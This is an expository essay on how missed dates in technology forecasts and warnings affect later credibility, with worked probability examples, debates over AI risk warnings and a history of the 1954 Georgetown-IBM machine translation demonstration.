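# What failed technology predictions cost later warnings

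## Dated predictions and the costs of missing them

In *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958), the artificial intelligence pioneers Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a digital computer would be the world's chess champion within ten years. No computer beat a reigning champion in a match until May 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue defeated Garry Kasparov by 3.5 points to 2.5 (IBM, *Deep Blue*).

Technologists and people who warn about technology often predict that something will happen by a certain date. When the date passes and it hasn't happened, people who heard the prediction may trust the next one less, even if it comes from someone else and is true. Researchers disagree about how large this effect is and whether it exists at all in some of the best-known cases.

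A dated prediction is a public claim that something will happen, or probably will, by a stated time. Some are promises of a benefit, usually made to win support or money, and others are warnings of a harm, made so that people will act to prevent it. Simon's chess prediction was closer to a promise. He made it in November 1957 at a professional society's banquet, in a lecture arguing that computers would soon take on managers' messier problems.

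Credibility is how reliable an audience thinks a speaker is, which may differ from the speaker's actual reliability. It also varies between listeners. The Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon* describes a chess expert who had read about the program behind Simon's prediction and immediately laughed at the claim. The missed date can have done little to lower Simon's credibility with that listener.

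A well-calibrated forecaster's stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If such a forecaster gives a hundred events a 70% chance each, about thirty will not happen, so some misses are a normal part of good forecasting. Simon and Newell gave no percentage. In the text that Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reproduces, the only hedge on the chess claim is that the rules might bar a computer from competing.

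### Median dates and modal years

Forecasters who give probabilities often spread them over many years, then have to choose one date to quote. Suppose a forecaster holds the following views about when a fusion plant will first sell electricity. The figures are invented.

| Year | Chance that it happens in this period | Chance that it has happened by the end |
|---|---|---|
| 2031 | 20% | 20% |
| 2032 | 15% | 35% |
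| 2033 | 12% | 47% |
| 2034 | 10% | 57% |
| 2035 to 2039 | 23% | 80% |
| 2040 or later, or never | 20% | |

The modal year is the year the forecaster thinks most likely, here 2031. The median date, here in 2034, is the date by which the forecaster thinks the event is 50% likely to have happened. On these numbers, there is an 80% chance that the modal year will end without a fusion plant. Even a well-calibrated forecaster will, by definition, see half of all median dates pass before the event happens.

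If one newspaper article gives a forecast as 2031 and the next gives it as 2034, readers will think it has moved three years later, even if the forecast itself hasn't changed. The AI Futures Project complains of a similar mix-up in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. (An AI timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of ability.) According to the group, *The Guardian*, *The Independent* and other papers compared its old most likely year with a new model output calculated from median settings. The group's medians had also moved later, but by less than the headlines implied.

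### What a miss can cost, and who pays

A credibility cost is a loss of belief, money or attention caused by a prediction missing its date. One loss can occur without the others. A funder may still believe in a technology but stop paying for it, and an official may think a warning is sound but no longer read it.

In *Strategic Warning*, the US intelligence analyst Cynthia Grabo recounts that in October 1969 a regular US intelligence report began forecasting a major North Vietnamese offensive in northern Laos. After eight weeks the analysts dropped the forecast because no offensive had come, readers had begun to question it, and the warning was losing its impact. The analysts did not think the forecast was wrong. They renewed it in mid-January, and the attack came in mid-February.

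People who predict a date that then passes without the event often lose credibility. Colonel Hans Oster, the deputy chief of German counterintelligence, secretly told the Dutch about nearly every date that Hitler set for invading western Europe, beginning with 12 November 1939. Hitler reportedly postponed the attack 29 times. When Oster gave a week's notice of the actual date, 10 May 1940, the Dutch did not alert their forces. Grabo treats this as a clear case of the cry-wolf effect, in which people respond less to a warning because earlier ones were false alarms. Later experiments on false alarms have had more mixed results.

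Failed predictions can also harm people who made none (spillover). In 1984, during a commercial boom in AI, the researcher Drew McDermott opened a panel by describing a "deep unease" among older colleagues that expectations were too high and would end in disaster for the field. Muehlhauser (2016), who studied past AI forecasts for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, traces the term "AI winter" to this panel. An AI winter is a period of reduced funding and interest in AI, which would hurt cautious researchers as well as those who had oversold the field.

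Missed predictions can also make people doubt later warnings from unrelated sources. For at least a year before June 1950, US intelligence received roughly one report a month that North Korea would attack on a particular date. Another came for June, and analysts gave it no more weight than the others. Grabo does not blame the analysts, since the sources were doubtful and North Korean or Soviet agents may have planted most of the reports. It is sometimes reasonable to trust warnings less after a bad record, but this becomes a problem when listeners cannot tell a good source from the earlier bad ones.

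### Failed promises, false alarms and prevented harms

A funder who backs a failed promise gets little for the money, but someone who heeds a false alarm, a warning not followed by the harm it named, loses only the cost of the precaution. If the precaution costs $1 and the harm would cost $100, acting makes sense whenever the chance of harm is above 1%. A source whose warnings are wrong nine times in ten can therefore still give excellent advice. Household smoke detectors work on this principle, and people tolerate the false alarms that cooking sets off.

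Fessler, Pisor and Navarrete (2014), in *Negatively-Biased Credulity and the Cultural Evolution of Beliefs*, argue that human belief evolved to have the same asymmetry. They wrote two versions of each of ten facts, one stressing a hazard and the other a benefit. Each of 202 American volunteers saw one version of each fact, presented as an excerpt from the news, and rated from 1 to 7 how likely it was to be true. Hazard versions averaged 4.74 and benefit versions 4.34, so warnings may start with a small advantage. However, the experiment measured belief only on first hearing, so it cannot show how much belief remains after a prediction fails.

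The asymmetry also depends on precautions requiring little sacrifice. If a government evacuates a city or halts an industry because of a warning and nothing happens, the people who made those sacrifices may feel much as a disappointed investor does.

A warning can also look wrong because it worked. Engineers say that a dam is weak, the owners reinforce it, the dam holds through the next flood, and onlookers conclude that it was never in danger. Writers on emergencies call this mistake the preparedness paradox. But people who warned of a danger that never existed can make the same defence. Telling a prevented harm from a false alarm therefore takes more evidence than a predicted date that passed quietly. It helps to know whether the workers who reinforced the dam found the cracks the engineers had described, and even more to know how similar dams fared without repairs. If they all held, the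 warning was probably a false alarm.

Sometimes a predicted harm happens later than predicted. Grabo cites a study of 162 planned military attacks, of which about 44% were delayed, about 5% began early and about 51% began on the planned date. Even a spy with perfect access to the plans would have named the wrong day nearly half the time. In August 1968 US intelligence judged that Soviet forces were ready to invade Czechoslovakia, then played down the danger when early August passed quietly, although the forces were still in place and growing. The invasion came on the night of 20 August. Grabo concluded that analysts should warn that an attack is probable and put little trust in any estimate of its timing.

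Some current warnings about AI are explicitly conditional, which makes them even harder to judge if nothing happens. Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who had just joined the OpenAI Foundation's board, spoke of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years" in a Toronto lecture in November 2026. EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026) adds that the three-year figure assumes that AI labs fail to take proactive steps. If the labs do take such steps and no takeover follows, that outcome won't show whether the forecast was right.

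Anyone alive to judge extinction warnings will have seen only ones that did not come true, because nobody would survive one that did. The essay *The Anti-Preparedness Paradox* describes one civilisation that watches for asteroids and deflects them, and another that does nothing. The second civilisation either sees no impact and feels vindicated, or is destroyed and cannot learn from its mistake. Listeners therefore have to judge people who warn of extinction on other evidence, such as their record on smaller and more frequent events.

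### How far one miss should lower trust

Suppose a listener thinks there is a 50% chance that a forecaster is reliable. The forecaster gives an event a 70% chance, and it does not happen. Events that a reliable forecaster gives a 70% chance fail to happen 30% of the time. Suppose that for an unreliable forecaster the figure is 90%. These numbers are invented, but Bayes' rule is the standard method for updating the listener's estimate.

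In a group of a hundred such forecasters, fifty of each type, fifteen of the reliable ones and forty-five of the unreliable ones will miss. Reliable forecasters account for fifteen of the sixty misses, so a miss should lower the listener's trust from 50% to 25%. If the forecast had been 30%, thirty-five of the reliable forecasters would have missed, along with the same forty-five unreliable ones, and trust should fall only to about 44%. The table extends the calculation to other forecasts.

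| Stated probability | How often a reliable forecaster misses | Trust after one miss |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 50% |
| 30% | 70% | 44% |
| 50% | 50% | 36% |
| 70% | 30% | 25% |
| 90% | 10% | 10% |
| 100% | never | 0% |

If a second 70% forecast also missed, trust would fall from 25% to 10%. If the first had come true, trust would have risen from 50% to about 88%.

Christiano's figures fall in different rows of the table. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) gives his one-year estimate of takeover risk, and on these assumptions a quiet year should not change trust in him at all. Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026) gives a different one-year estimate, a 1 in 3 chance of AI powerful enough to overthrow the government if nobody slows down. A miss on that estimate should lower trust in him a little, and three quiet years without action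 by the labs should lower it more.

All this assumes that the listener heard the probability and judges the forecaster by results. Many listeners have no results to go on. In *The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust*, von Sydow, Merdes and Hahn (2019) distinguish trust based on outcomes from trust based on how well a source agrees with what the listener already believes. They simulated groups whose members judged one another by agreement, and some groups split into lasting opposed camps, each counting the other's reports as evidence for its own view. People who judge forecasters this way can dismiss or forgive one long before the predicted date.

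A missed prediction can also teach listeners about a forecaster's habits. *Learning to Interpret Forecasts* (Lukyanov and Ogorodnikov, 2026) models a forecasting service whose method is persistently biased in one direction. Customers who learn the bias can correct for it. In the paper's numerical example, a first forecast based on thin evidence removes only 2% of customers' expected error, compared with 8% for a better-researched one. But it reveals more about the bias, so the next forecast removes 37% of the error instead of 27%. By the same logic, someone who always names dates ten years too early can still be informative if listeners have noticed the pattern.

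### Recognising a real cost

Showing that a missed date damaged credibility requires evidence that trust or funding fell after the miss and that other causes do not explain the fall. The order of events is weak evidence, because funders cut budgets and audiences lose interest for many reasons.

The causes are hard to separate in the case of the Met Office, the UK's weather service. In April 2009 it announced that the country was "odds-on for a barbecue summer", and July was one of the wettest on record. The forecast had rested on a 65% probability. Plus' *Met Office in for another roasting* (2009) reports that the Met Office revealed this in August, but the news report *Will the UK get a sizzling summer?*, from the time of the announcement, already mentions a 35% chance of a rainy summer. On the invented numbers above, a miss at 65% should have cut trust from 50% to 28%, while a listener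 who had taken the slogan as a guarantee would have had no trust left.

The Met Office then put the chance of a cold winter at 1 in 7, and the coldest winter since 1978/79 followed. In March 2010 it stopped publishing seasonal forecasts. BBC News' *Met Office ends season forecasts* links the decision to criticism of the misses. *Met Office to drop seasonal forecasts* (2010) attributes it to customer research, which suggested that the public would find a monthly forecast more useful. A University of Reading blog post cites another official reason, that such forecasts are difficult to get right. The blogger doubts this explanation because forecasters had known about the difficulty for years, and thinks the forecasts' end probably began with the barbecue slogan.

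The blogger may well be right, but customers might have preferred a monthly forecast even if the seasonal one had not just embarrassed the Met Office, and the slogan was one of several misses. Separating these causes would require figures for public trust in the Met Office before April 2009 and after the bad winter, and ideally the same figures for a weather service without a run of misses.

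## Three views of what a missed date does to later warnings

Better figures on public trust in the Met Office would show how much trust its failed forecasts lost, but not whether the public was right to lose it. People who argue about AI disagree on both points. Some who fear the technology think that early warnings with wrong dates will make people ignore later, true ones. Sceptics think people are right to doubt the later warnings, because so many earlier alarms came to nothing. Others who fear AI think that false alarms do little harm, or that the harm is worth accepting.

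One person can hold more than one of these views, because audiences may well stop listening after a false alarm even when they would be wiser to keep listening.

### Warning too early

In 2023, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies the risks of AI at the University of Cambridge, described the fear that people would stop listening to later warnings. Over the previous few months, prominent AI scientists and company heads had backed the claim that AI could cause human extinction, and political leaders had promised to examine it. Ó hÉigeartaigh thought this success for campaigners might have come too soon.

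Ó hÉigeartaigh began with what the public had heard. Colleagues outside the field often thought the danger from AI was close, and some experts had named dates. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, was talking of 5 to 20 years. Ó hÉigeartaigh thought AI able to cause extinction was most likely more than ten years away, and perhaps more than twenty or thirty, but he admitted that he had no rigorous model behind this.

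He then imagined a 2028 in which AI has brought the expected benefits and made known harms somewhat worse, but has caused nothing close to a catastrophe. The alarm of 2023 looks "a bit silly", and people remember it as they remember *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 book about the dangers of unchecked growth that many now regard as a failed prophecy. Politicians who put some of their reputation behind the issue are embarrassed. The danger becomes acute only then. Leaders need to act together, but they are harder to persuade because they remember how foolish people looked the last time.

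Ó hÉigeartaigh mainly advised people to admit that nobody knew the date. He did not conclude that campaigners should have kept quiet, since he thought research and regulation might need decades of preparation.

Readers of Ó hÉigeartaigh's post challenged his picture of 2028. One replied that AI would still be doing impressive new things in 2033 even if transformative AI were twenty or thirty years off. People would sense that more was coming, the reader argued, so few would accuse the campaigners of 2023 of crying wolf. Ó hÉigeartaigh called this a strong counterargument and thought it plausible or even likely. Another reader expected AI to stay in the public eye even if research stalled, because companies would keep putting existing models into schools, offices and private life.

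But an impressive technology can also look safe. Someone who uses AI every day without coming to harm has personal evidence against the warnings. One commenter expected such people to say that the "doomers" had held back something wonderful. Smaller harms don't clearly make people take warnings of extinction more seriously either. People worry about AI after a wave of job losses, or when a chatbot seems to have encouraged a suicide, but they may then ask for rules on jobs and chatbots without becoming more worried about extinction.

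AI has stayed impressive since 2023, as the readers expected. But their optimism was mostly about public interest in AI, and people can be fascinated by a technology without believing a particular warning about it.

The premise about timing is also open to challenge. If Paul Christiano was right in November 2026 that there is a high risk of AI takeover within three years, there may be no quiet decade in which anyone could lose credibility. But if three years pass without a takeover, the people who repeated his warning will face a loss of credibility sooner than Ó hÉigeartaigh expected.

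His last premise was that leaders who have heard one false alarm are harder to persuade. A commenter offered nuclear war as a counterexample. Campaigners have warned of it since the 1960s, and people still take them seriously although it hasn't happened. The commenter called this a casual impression and asked for a proper historical study. Nuclear war is also easier to warn about than AI, because everyone knows what nuclear weapons did to Hiroshima. Campaigners have only had to argue about how likely a war is, while people who warn of extinction by AI must also persuade listeners that it is possible.

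A missed date may also weaken warnings about other dangers. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, told the television presenter Anderson Cooper in 2026 that the human species might not be here in five years. The cognitive scientist Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, replied that AI was already doing harm and posed many real risks, and that the constant focus on the end of the world had made the situation worse. Coxon's five years had barely begun, so Marcus was objecting to where attention was going rather than to a missed date. If the five years pass without a catastrophe, fewer listeners may also believe people with better-founded warnings.

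### A long record of failed alarms

Sceptics consider this loss of belief fair. In *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, the political scientist Mueller (2026) lists about a century of predictions that civilisation was near its end. After the First World War, the British prime minister and many others said that the next war would wipe out European civilisation. They had poison gas in mind, but armies hardly used it in the next war. After 1945, the novelist H. G. Wells thought that the end of everything we call life was close, and the diplomat Joseph Grew was certain of a war with the Soviet Union. In 1979, Hans Morgenthau, a leading scholar of international relations, saw the world moving "ineluctably" towards nuclear war.

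The Cold War instead ended with almost no shots fired. According to Mueller, the alarmists moved on to Japan, then China, then terrorism, and now AI, which supposedly has a 10% chance of wiping out humanity within a decade.

One view is that eminent people have predicted catastrophe many times with great confidence, and the catastrophes did not come. The AI warnings resemble those predictions, so on this view a listener should start by assuming that they will turn out the same way. *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, an essay from the think tank CSIS, makes the argument more bluntly, treating AI as one more panic after a series of mistaken ones. Its examples include a 1964 magazine article announcing an age of famine.

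The science writer Ball (2026) argues in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* that most predictions by people who work in AI have been wrong, and that working in the industry makes them less reliable as commentators. But if their usual mistake has been to expect new abilities too soon, their record is a reason to push their dates back. It is weaker evidence about whether the abilities would be dangerous when they came.

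Mueller's list contains only alarms that failed. It leaves out cases such as tobacco and lead in petrol, where people were too slow to worry. To show that alarms are usually false, someone would have to collect warnings without knowing how they turned out, then count how many were false. Neither Mueller nor CSIS has done this.

It also isn't clear that all of Mueller's cases were false alarms. The war that people feared in the 1920s came and killed tens of millions, even if European civilisation survived. Mueller approvingly quotes a *New York Times* editorial's argument that society can restrain a dangerous innovation once it decides to. If restraint is why there has been no nuclear war, frightening predictions may have helped produce that restraint.

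### Dangers that grow

In *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument*, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander argues against dismissing a warning because earlier warnings were not followed by harm. He imagines a patient who wants to try an experimental drug. The doctor warns against taking 100 mg because nobody knows whether it is safe, but the patient takes it and is fine. The doctor then warns against going higher, and the patient takes 250 mg and later 500 mg without harm. The patient decides the doctor is a fraud, takes 1,000 mg, and dies.

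The doctor warned that some dose would be fatal and that nobody knew which, but never predicted that 100 mg would kill. Alexander thinks AI is like this. Campaigners asked for safety tests on models of a certain size, those models turned out to be safe, and critics now treat requests to test bigger models as proof that the campaigners are oversensitive.

He also calculates how much a listener should change their mind when a feared event doesn't happen. His example is the fear that Western weapons for Ukraine would provoke Russia into using a nuclear weapon. On one theory, each new type of weapon carries a 2% chance of this, and on the other it carries none. A listener starts by thinking the two theories equally likely. If the first is true, the chance of three deliveries passing without a nuclear attack is 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98, or about 94%. If the second is true, it is 100%. After three such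 deliveries, the listener should give the first theory a 48.5% chance of being true, only slightly below the initial 50%.

Alexander sees that people could use this reasoning to excuse any alarm. His example of someone who doesn't deserve the excuse is Penny Panic, who says before every election that the Republicans will abolish democracy if they win. There is no reason to think that this becomes more likely with each election, unlike the danger from a drug, which grows with each increase in dose. Suppose Penny puts the chance at 90%, and a listener who thought it was tiny gives their two opinions equal weight at first. The listener's estimate rises to 45%. After three Republican terms with democracy intact, it should fall to 0.09%.

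Even when a danger does grow, that cannot excuse missed dates forever. One reader asked how many doses the patient would have to survive before the doctor accepted that the drug was harmless. The table gives an answer for a simple case with invented numbers, in which a listener is 90% sure that AI will cause a catastrophe within twenty years and thinks each of those years equally likely.

| Quiet years so far | Belief that a catastrophe will come within the twenty years | Chance that it comes in the next year |
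|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 4.5% |
| 5 | 87% | 5.8% |
| 10 | 82% | 8.2% |
| 15 | 69% | 14% |
| 19 | 31% | 31% |

After ten quiet years, the listener should be a little less confident that the catastrophe will ever come. But the chance that it comes in the next year is nearly double what it was in the first, because the remaining probability is spread over fewer years. So a sceptic is right that the warning has become less believable, and a campaigner is also right that the coming year needs more caution than the first.

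The result depends on the listener having good reason to expect the catastrophe within a limited period. Alexander says only that it would be surprising if AI were still harmless in 2500, which is much easier to accept than a prediction of catastrophe within twenty years. Mueller would presumably put the AI campaigners in the same class as Penny. His essay does not discuss whether AI is becoming more capable, which is the main way AI might differ from the dangers on his list.

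Sceptics have made forecasts too. The psychologist Steven Pinker and Alexander argued about AI in a series of open letters in autumn 2026. By Alexander's account, Pinker had doubted since 2019 that AI would become much more intelligent than it already was. In a 2022 debate, they discussed the failure of early language models at sums as simple as adding one trophy to two. Alexander expected bigger models to get these right, and Pinker guessed that they wouldn't. Alexander (2026) points out in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* that GPT-4 did the sums easily. A later OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

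Anyone who discounts AI warnings because earlier predictions failed should also discount reassurance from people who, like Pinker, have made failed predictions of their own. Still, Pinker's errors were about how capable AI would become, and someone can be right about that but wrong about whether AI will kill anyone.

Alexander co-wrote "AI 2027", a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI eventually exterminates humanity. In *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, Pinker (2026) replied in late November 2026 that the authors' most likely year had been 2027, then about six weeks away, although he added that their medians were somewhat later. In the scenario, AI becomes superhuman in 2027 but kills most people only in mid-2030, so a 2027 without superhuman AI would count more against the authors' timing than against their fear of extinction.

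### False alarms that are worth it

Katja Grace, who leads the research group AI Impacts, thinks people are far too afraid of raising a false alarm. The reasoning is the same as for smoke detectors. If a wolf attack is a hundred times worse than villagers turning out for nothing, up to 99 false alarms are worth it to stop one attack.

She also thinks people misuse the fable. The boy in the story lied, but people now say "crying wolf" of anyone who is openly alarmed about something that turns out fine, and they treat even one such alarm as an embarrassment. Several people have asked Grace whether AI safety researchers cried wolf over some earlier GPT model. She was not aware of any who had, and thinks she probably just said so. She later regretted that answer, because in giving it she accepted that a single mistaken warning would have been shameful.

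She argues that this shame keeps people quiet until the danger is undeniable, which makes for a poor warning system. The most useful warnings are often about bad events that are still unlikely. If the person giving the warning is right about the odds, the event usually won't happen.

Some evidence suggests that people do hold back in this way. *Crying wolf* (Caviola, Coleman and colleagues, 2024) reports ten studies with 5,342 participants. In one, 397 Americans imagined that they were experts who saw a 5% chance of an extremely dangerous new virus within three years. A $10 billion vaccine programme would prevent all the harm but would be a waste if no virus came. On a scale from 1 to 7, their average willingness to warn society was 4.56 if the public would know their names and 5.25 if they could stay anonymous. In another study, 500 AI researchers were more worried about criticism for warning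 of an unlikely but severe AI risk than for warning of a likely but milder one. The situations were imagined and the differences were moderate, but the reluctance might be stronger with a real career at stake.

The fear of blame also has a basis. Caviola and colleagues found that people, including judges and lawyers, thought a decision to warn was less justified when the risk did not materialise.

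Critics can attack the ratio of a hundred to one because false alarms can themselves be catastrophic, as Pinker argues in an essay adapted from his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*. His examples are the fear of a "missile gap" that did not exist, which set off the nuclear arms race of the 1960s, and the fear of Iraqi nuclear weapons, which helped to justify the invasion of 2003. He adds that people have a limited supply of money, thought and anxiety, so using it on an imaginary danger leaves less for climate change and nuclear war. Some people may also give up. In a 2013 survey in four English-speaking countries, most of the respondents who expected their way of life to end within a century agreed that people should concentrate on looking after themselves and those they love.

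Pinker's two military cases show that the damage from a false alarm depends on how people respond to it. A government that invades a country over a mistaken warning loses far more than one that pays for unnecessary safety tests. Grace's arithmetic is therefore more convincing for small precautions than for a long halt to AI development, and anyone who uses it should say which precaution they mean.

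A reader of Grace's essay pointed out that the shepherd and the neighbours may weigh false alarms differently. For the shepherd, losing the flock is a hundred times worse than a false alarm. For the neighbours, who have to leave their beds and own none of the sheep, it may be only ten times worse. They will stop coming long before the ninety-ninth false alarm, however sensible the shepherd's calculation is. AI campaigners similarly ask companies, governments and users to make sacrifices, although these groups would be among the victims if the warnings of extinction were right.

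Grace also doesn't want to excuse alarmists forever. She admits that someone who only ever warns of small chances can always say afterwards that the disaster was unlikely. Mueller makes the same complaint, joking that if humanity is still here in ten years, the people who gave a 10% chance of extinction will announce that they were "90 percent right". Grace proposes collecting people's predictions and scoring them. That works for forecasters who make many predictions about ordinary events, but no one can build up a track record on extinction itself.

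Grace mainly says how people should treat a mistaken warning, while Ó hÉigeartaigh predicted how they will treat it. Both could be right, in which case anyone who wants to give a warning today has to allow for listeners who will hold a false alarm against them.

### When a warning pays

Grace's calculation can include the harm from lost credibility. Meteorologists often judge a forecast by comparing the cost of a precaution with the loss it prevents. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (Roulston and Smith, 2004) makes a similar addition to this method by assuming that users comply less often as false alarms become more common. The example here is simpler, and all its numbers are invented.

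In a simple example, a harm would cause a loss of 100, and heeding a warning would prevent that loss but cause a loss of 1. People heed 90% of warnings. If the chance of the harm is p, heeding a warning gains 100p − 1 on average, so issuing one gains 0.9 × (100p − 1). If warnings don't reduce credibility, issuing one is worthwhile whenever p is above 1%.

Suppose that after a false alarm people heed one later warning 80% of the time instead of 90%. The later warning has a 10% chance of being true and concerns a harm of the same size, so heeding it gains 0.1 × 100 − 1 = 9 on average. The drop of 10 percentage points therefore reduces the average gain by 0.9. This loss occurs only if the first warning is false, which has a probability of 1 − p, so the average loss is 0.9 × (1 − p).

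The first warning is worth giving if 0.9 × (100p − 1) is greater than 0.9 × (1 − p). Dividing both sides by 0.9 gives 100p − 1 > 1 − p, so p must be above 2/101, or about 2%. The loss of credibility doubles this threshold to a level that is still low. Up to about 49 false alarms for each true one would be acceptable, instead of 99.

The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Changed assumption | Chance of harm above which the first warning pays |
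|---|---|
| None | 2.0% |
| After a false alarm, nobody heeds the later warning | 9.2% |
| The later warning is certain to be true | 10.8% |
| The false alarm weakens 10 later warnings | 10.0% |
| The false alarm weakens 100 later warnings | 50.5% |
| The later harm is 10 times as large | 10.8% |
| The later harm is 100 times as large | 53.1% |

The size of the later harm changes the result most, followed closely by the number of later warnings affected. Heeding can't fall below zero and a warning can't be more than certain, so those two assumptions can raise the threshold only to about 10%, but the later harm has no such limit. Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument is strongest if people use up their credibility warning about minor dangers, such as the misuse of today's chatbots, and then need it to warn of extinction.

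If the early warning is also about extinction, both harms are enormous. Suppose each does damage of 10,000, with everything else as in the original example. Without any loss of credibility, warning would be worthwhile if the chance of extinction were above 0.01%. The loss of credibility raises that threshold about a hundredfold, to 1.1%, but someone who believes there is a 10% chance of extinction should still speak up.

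The calculation leaves out the credibility that an expert who foresaw a disaster and kept quiet would also lose when it came. Allowing for this would lower the threshold. The fall from 90% to 80% is a guess too, and real audiences may hardly react to a false alarm.

### Four questions that divide the views

Evidence could settle a good part of this disagreement. The people who hold these views would expect different answers to four questions.

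1. Did missed dates cause the funding cuts that people blame on them? The usual histories of machine translation and early AI describe bold promises, disappointment and then the loss of money. These are the best-known examples of a large credibility cost, and they support the fear of a lost hearing only if the disappointment caused the cuts. The historian Thomas Haigh, for one, disputes the usual account of AI funding in the 1970s.

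2. Does disbelief spread to other people who warn? In the worked example, this affects how many later warnings one false alarm weakens. A columnist in The Spectator's *No sacred cows* doubts AI warnings and remarks that the new prophets appeared "just as the bottom fell out of the market for climate alarmism". He seems to be holding one group's record against another. It would take surveys or experiments to show whether many people do the same.

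3. Does careful wording limit the damage? Mueller thinks that Morgenthau undercut his own credibility by saying that nothing could prevent a nuclear war, and that AI alarmists have been more "cagey". Kat Woods, in *The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf*, asks listeners not to write off someone whose unlikely danger fails to appear, and to ask instead whether the chance was high enough to justify precautions. That helps only if listeners remember the 5%.

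4. Have warnings about AI in fact lost their hearing? Ó hÉigeartaigh feared that by 2028 they would have. Mueller, who has much less sympathy for the people giving them, doubts that they will pay any price. If we are still here in ten years, he writes, "few will likely even notice".

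## Machine translation promises and the loss of US funding

A public demonstration in 1954 persuaded Americans that computers would soon translate Russian. Government funding followed, but the translations stayed poor. In 1966 an official committee called ALPAC (the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee) published a damning report, and most of the money stopped. The committee's own accounts suggest that the missed date mattered less to the loss of funding than the usual history of machine translation implies.

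### The demonstration of January 1954

On 7 January 1954, at IBM's headquarters in New York, an operator who knew no Russian punched Russian sentences onto cards, and an IBM 701 computer printed an English translation every six or seven seconds. IBM's press release, *701 Translator* (1954), called the result "an unqualified success", and the next day the story made the front pages of *The New York Times* and other major papers.

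The linguist Léon Dostert of Georgetown University had started the project. He had set up the simultaneous interpreting at the Nuremberg trials, and in 1952 he went to the first conference on machine translation as a sceptic. He left convinced and decided that a small working experiment would achieve more than further theory. His colleague Paul Garvin worked out the rules, and Peter Sheridan of IBM wrote the program.

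Hutchins's *The first public demonstration of machine translation* reconstructs how the program worked. Its dictionary held 250 Russian stems, endings and whole words, each with at most two English equivalents. Six rules chose between the equivalents or swapped neighbouring words. The stem *ugl-*, for example, can mean "coal" or "angle", so a code in its entry made the program check the ending that followed. The ending *-a* had the code for the second equivalent, so the program translated *ugla* as "angle". It translated *uglya* as "coal". The program checked only neighbouring words and had no way to tell a noun from a verb.

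Dostert and Garvin chose about sixty sentences and included in the dictionary only the words those sentences needed. Most were short statements about chemistry, such as "Starch is produced out of potatoes". About a dozen dealt with general subjects, and reporters mostly quoted those. None of the sixty or so sentences was a question or contained a negative or a subordinate clause.

Garvin also fitted the codes to the sentences. The Russian verb *yavlyayetsya* can mean "appears" or "constitutes", among other things. The program correctly printed "Vladimir appears for work late in the morning" because Garvin had given the name Vladimir the code for "appears". In a sentence about the science of oxygen compounds, the program used "constitutes" because of a code on "compounds", although the subject of the verb was "science".

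The demonstration was partly rigged, since the general sentences worked only because Garvin had written entries specially for them. The program did run, and by Hutchins's account it could have translated more chemistry sentences with the same patterns if someone had added the vocabulary. When the Georgetown team began full-scale research, it examined the method for a few months and then abandoned it.

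### What Dostert predicted

Dostert's forecast was more careful than its reputation suggests. He said in IBM's press release that nobody could yet put a Russian book in at one end and get an English book out at the other. But he predicted that "five, perhaps three years hence", electronic translation "in important functional areas of several languages may well be an accomplished fact". He probably meant technical fields by "functional areas", since he expected to start with a separate dictionary for each. He called the demonstration a "Kitty Hawk", after the place where the Wright brothers made their first short flights.

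Newspapers were less careful. In *The New York Times*, Plumb (1954) left out Dostert's "may well be" and reported that IBM expected to have a purpose-built translating machine within three to five years, and that the Georgetown scholars believed they could finish their part by then. *The Christian Science Monitor* said that within a few years electronic brains would be translating "all languages with equal aplomb and dispatch". In the *New York Herald Tribune*, Ubell (1954) reported that Dostert estimated three to five years for a different machine, one that could read printed text without punched cards.

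The five years ended in January 1959. Whether Dostert was badly wrong depends on what he had promised. By 1963 Georgetown had installed working systems at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee and at a European nuclear research centre in Italy. In the summer of 1964 a US Air Force system was translating about 100,000 words of Russian a day, and human editors corrected the output. If the promise was rough translation for specialists, it came true a few years late. But in 1955 Dostert had claimed that the experiment gave no support to the idea that people would have to edit the text before or after translation. By that standard, his prediction had not come true by 1966.

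Georgetown had already benefited from the promise. According to Hutchins, one of Dostert's main aims was to attract research money, and the CIA supplied about $400,000 over three years, followed by nearly $1.5 million. The publicity also encouraged new research groups in the United States, Europe and the Soviet Union. A more modest forecast might have attracted less money, so any later loss of funding has to be weighed against these gains.

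### Bar-Hillel's objection

A more sceptical forecast was available to the sponsors before Dostert's. In 1951 the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) hired the philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel to survey the prospects for machine translation. Bar-Hillel (1953) wrote that highly accurate, fully automatic translation seemed "out of the question in the near future".

Bar-Hillel (1960) later went further, arguing in *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* that the goal was out of reach. His example was the sentence "The box was in the pen", from a story about a child looking for a toy box. Readers understand that the pen is a playpen because they know a toy box is too big to fit inside a writing pen. Neither the grammar nor the neighbouring words reveal this. A computer would need a huge store of everyday knowledge, and Bar-Hillel thought it absurd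 to expect anyone to supply one.

Bar-Hillel (1960), in *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages*, predicted that people and machines working together would soon be able to produce good commercial translations. But Bar-Hillel (1962) was quite certain that the quality of unaided machine translation "will never approach that of qualified human translators", even for scientific texts. He described those who agreed with him as a small but apparently growing minority.

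### How ALPAC reached its verdict

The Defense Department, the CIA and the National Science Foundation funded most of the American research. In 1963 they asked for outside advice, and ALPAC first met in April 1964 under John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories. Two of its members had worked on machine translation and become disillusioned with its progress.

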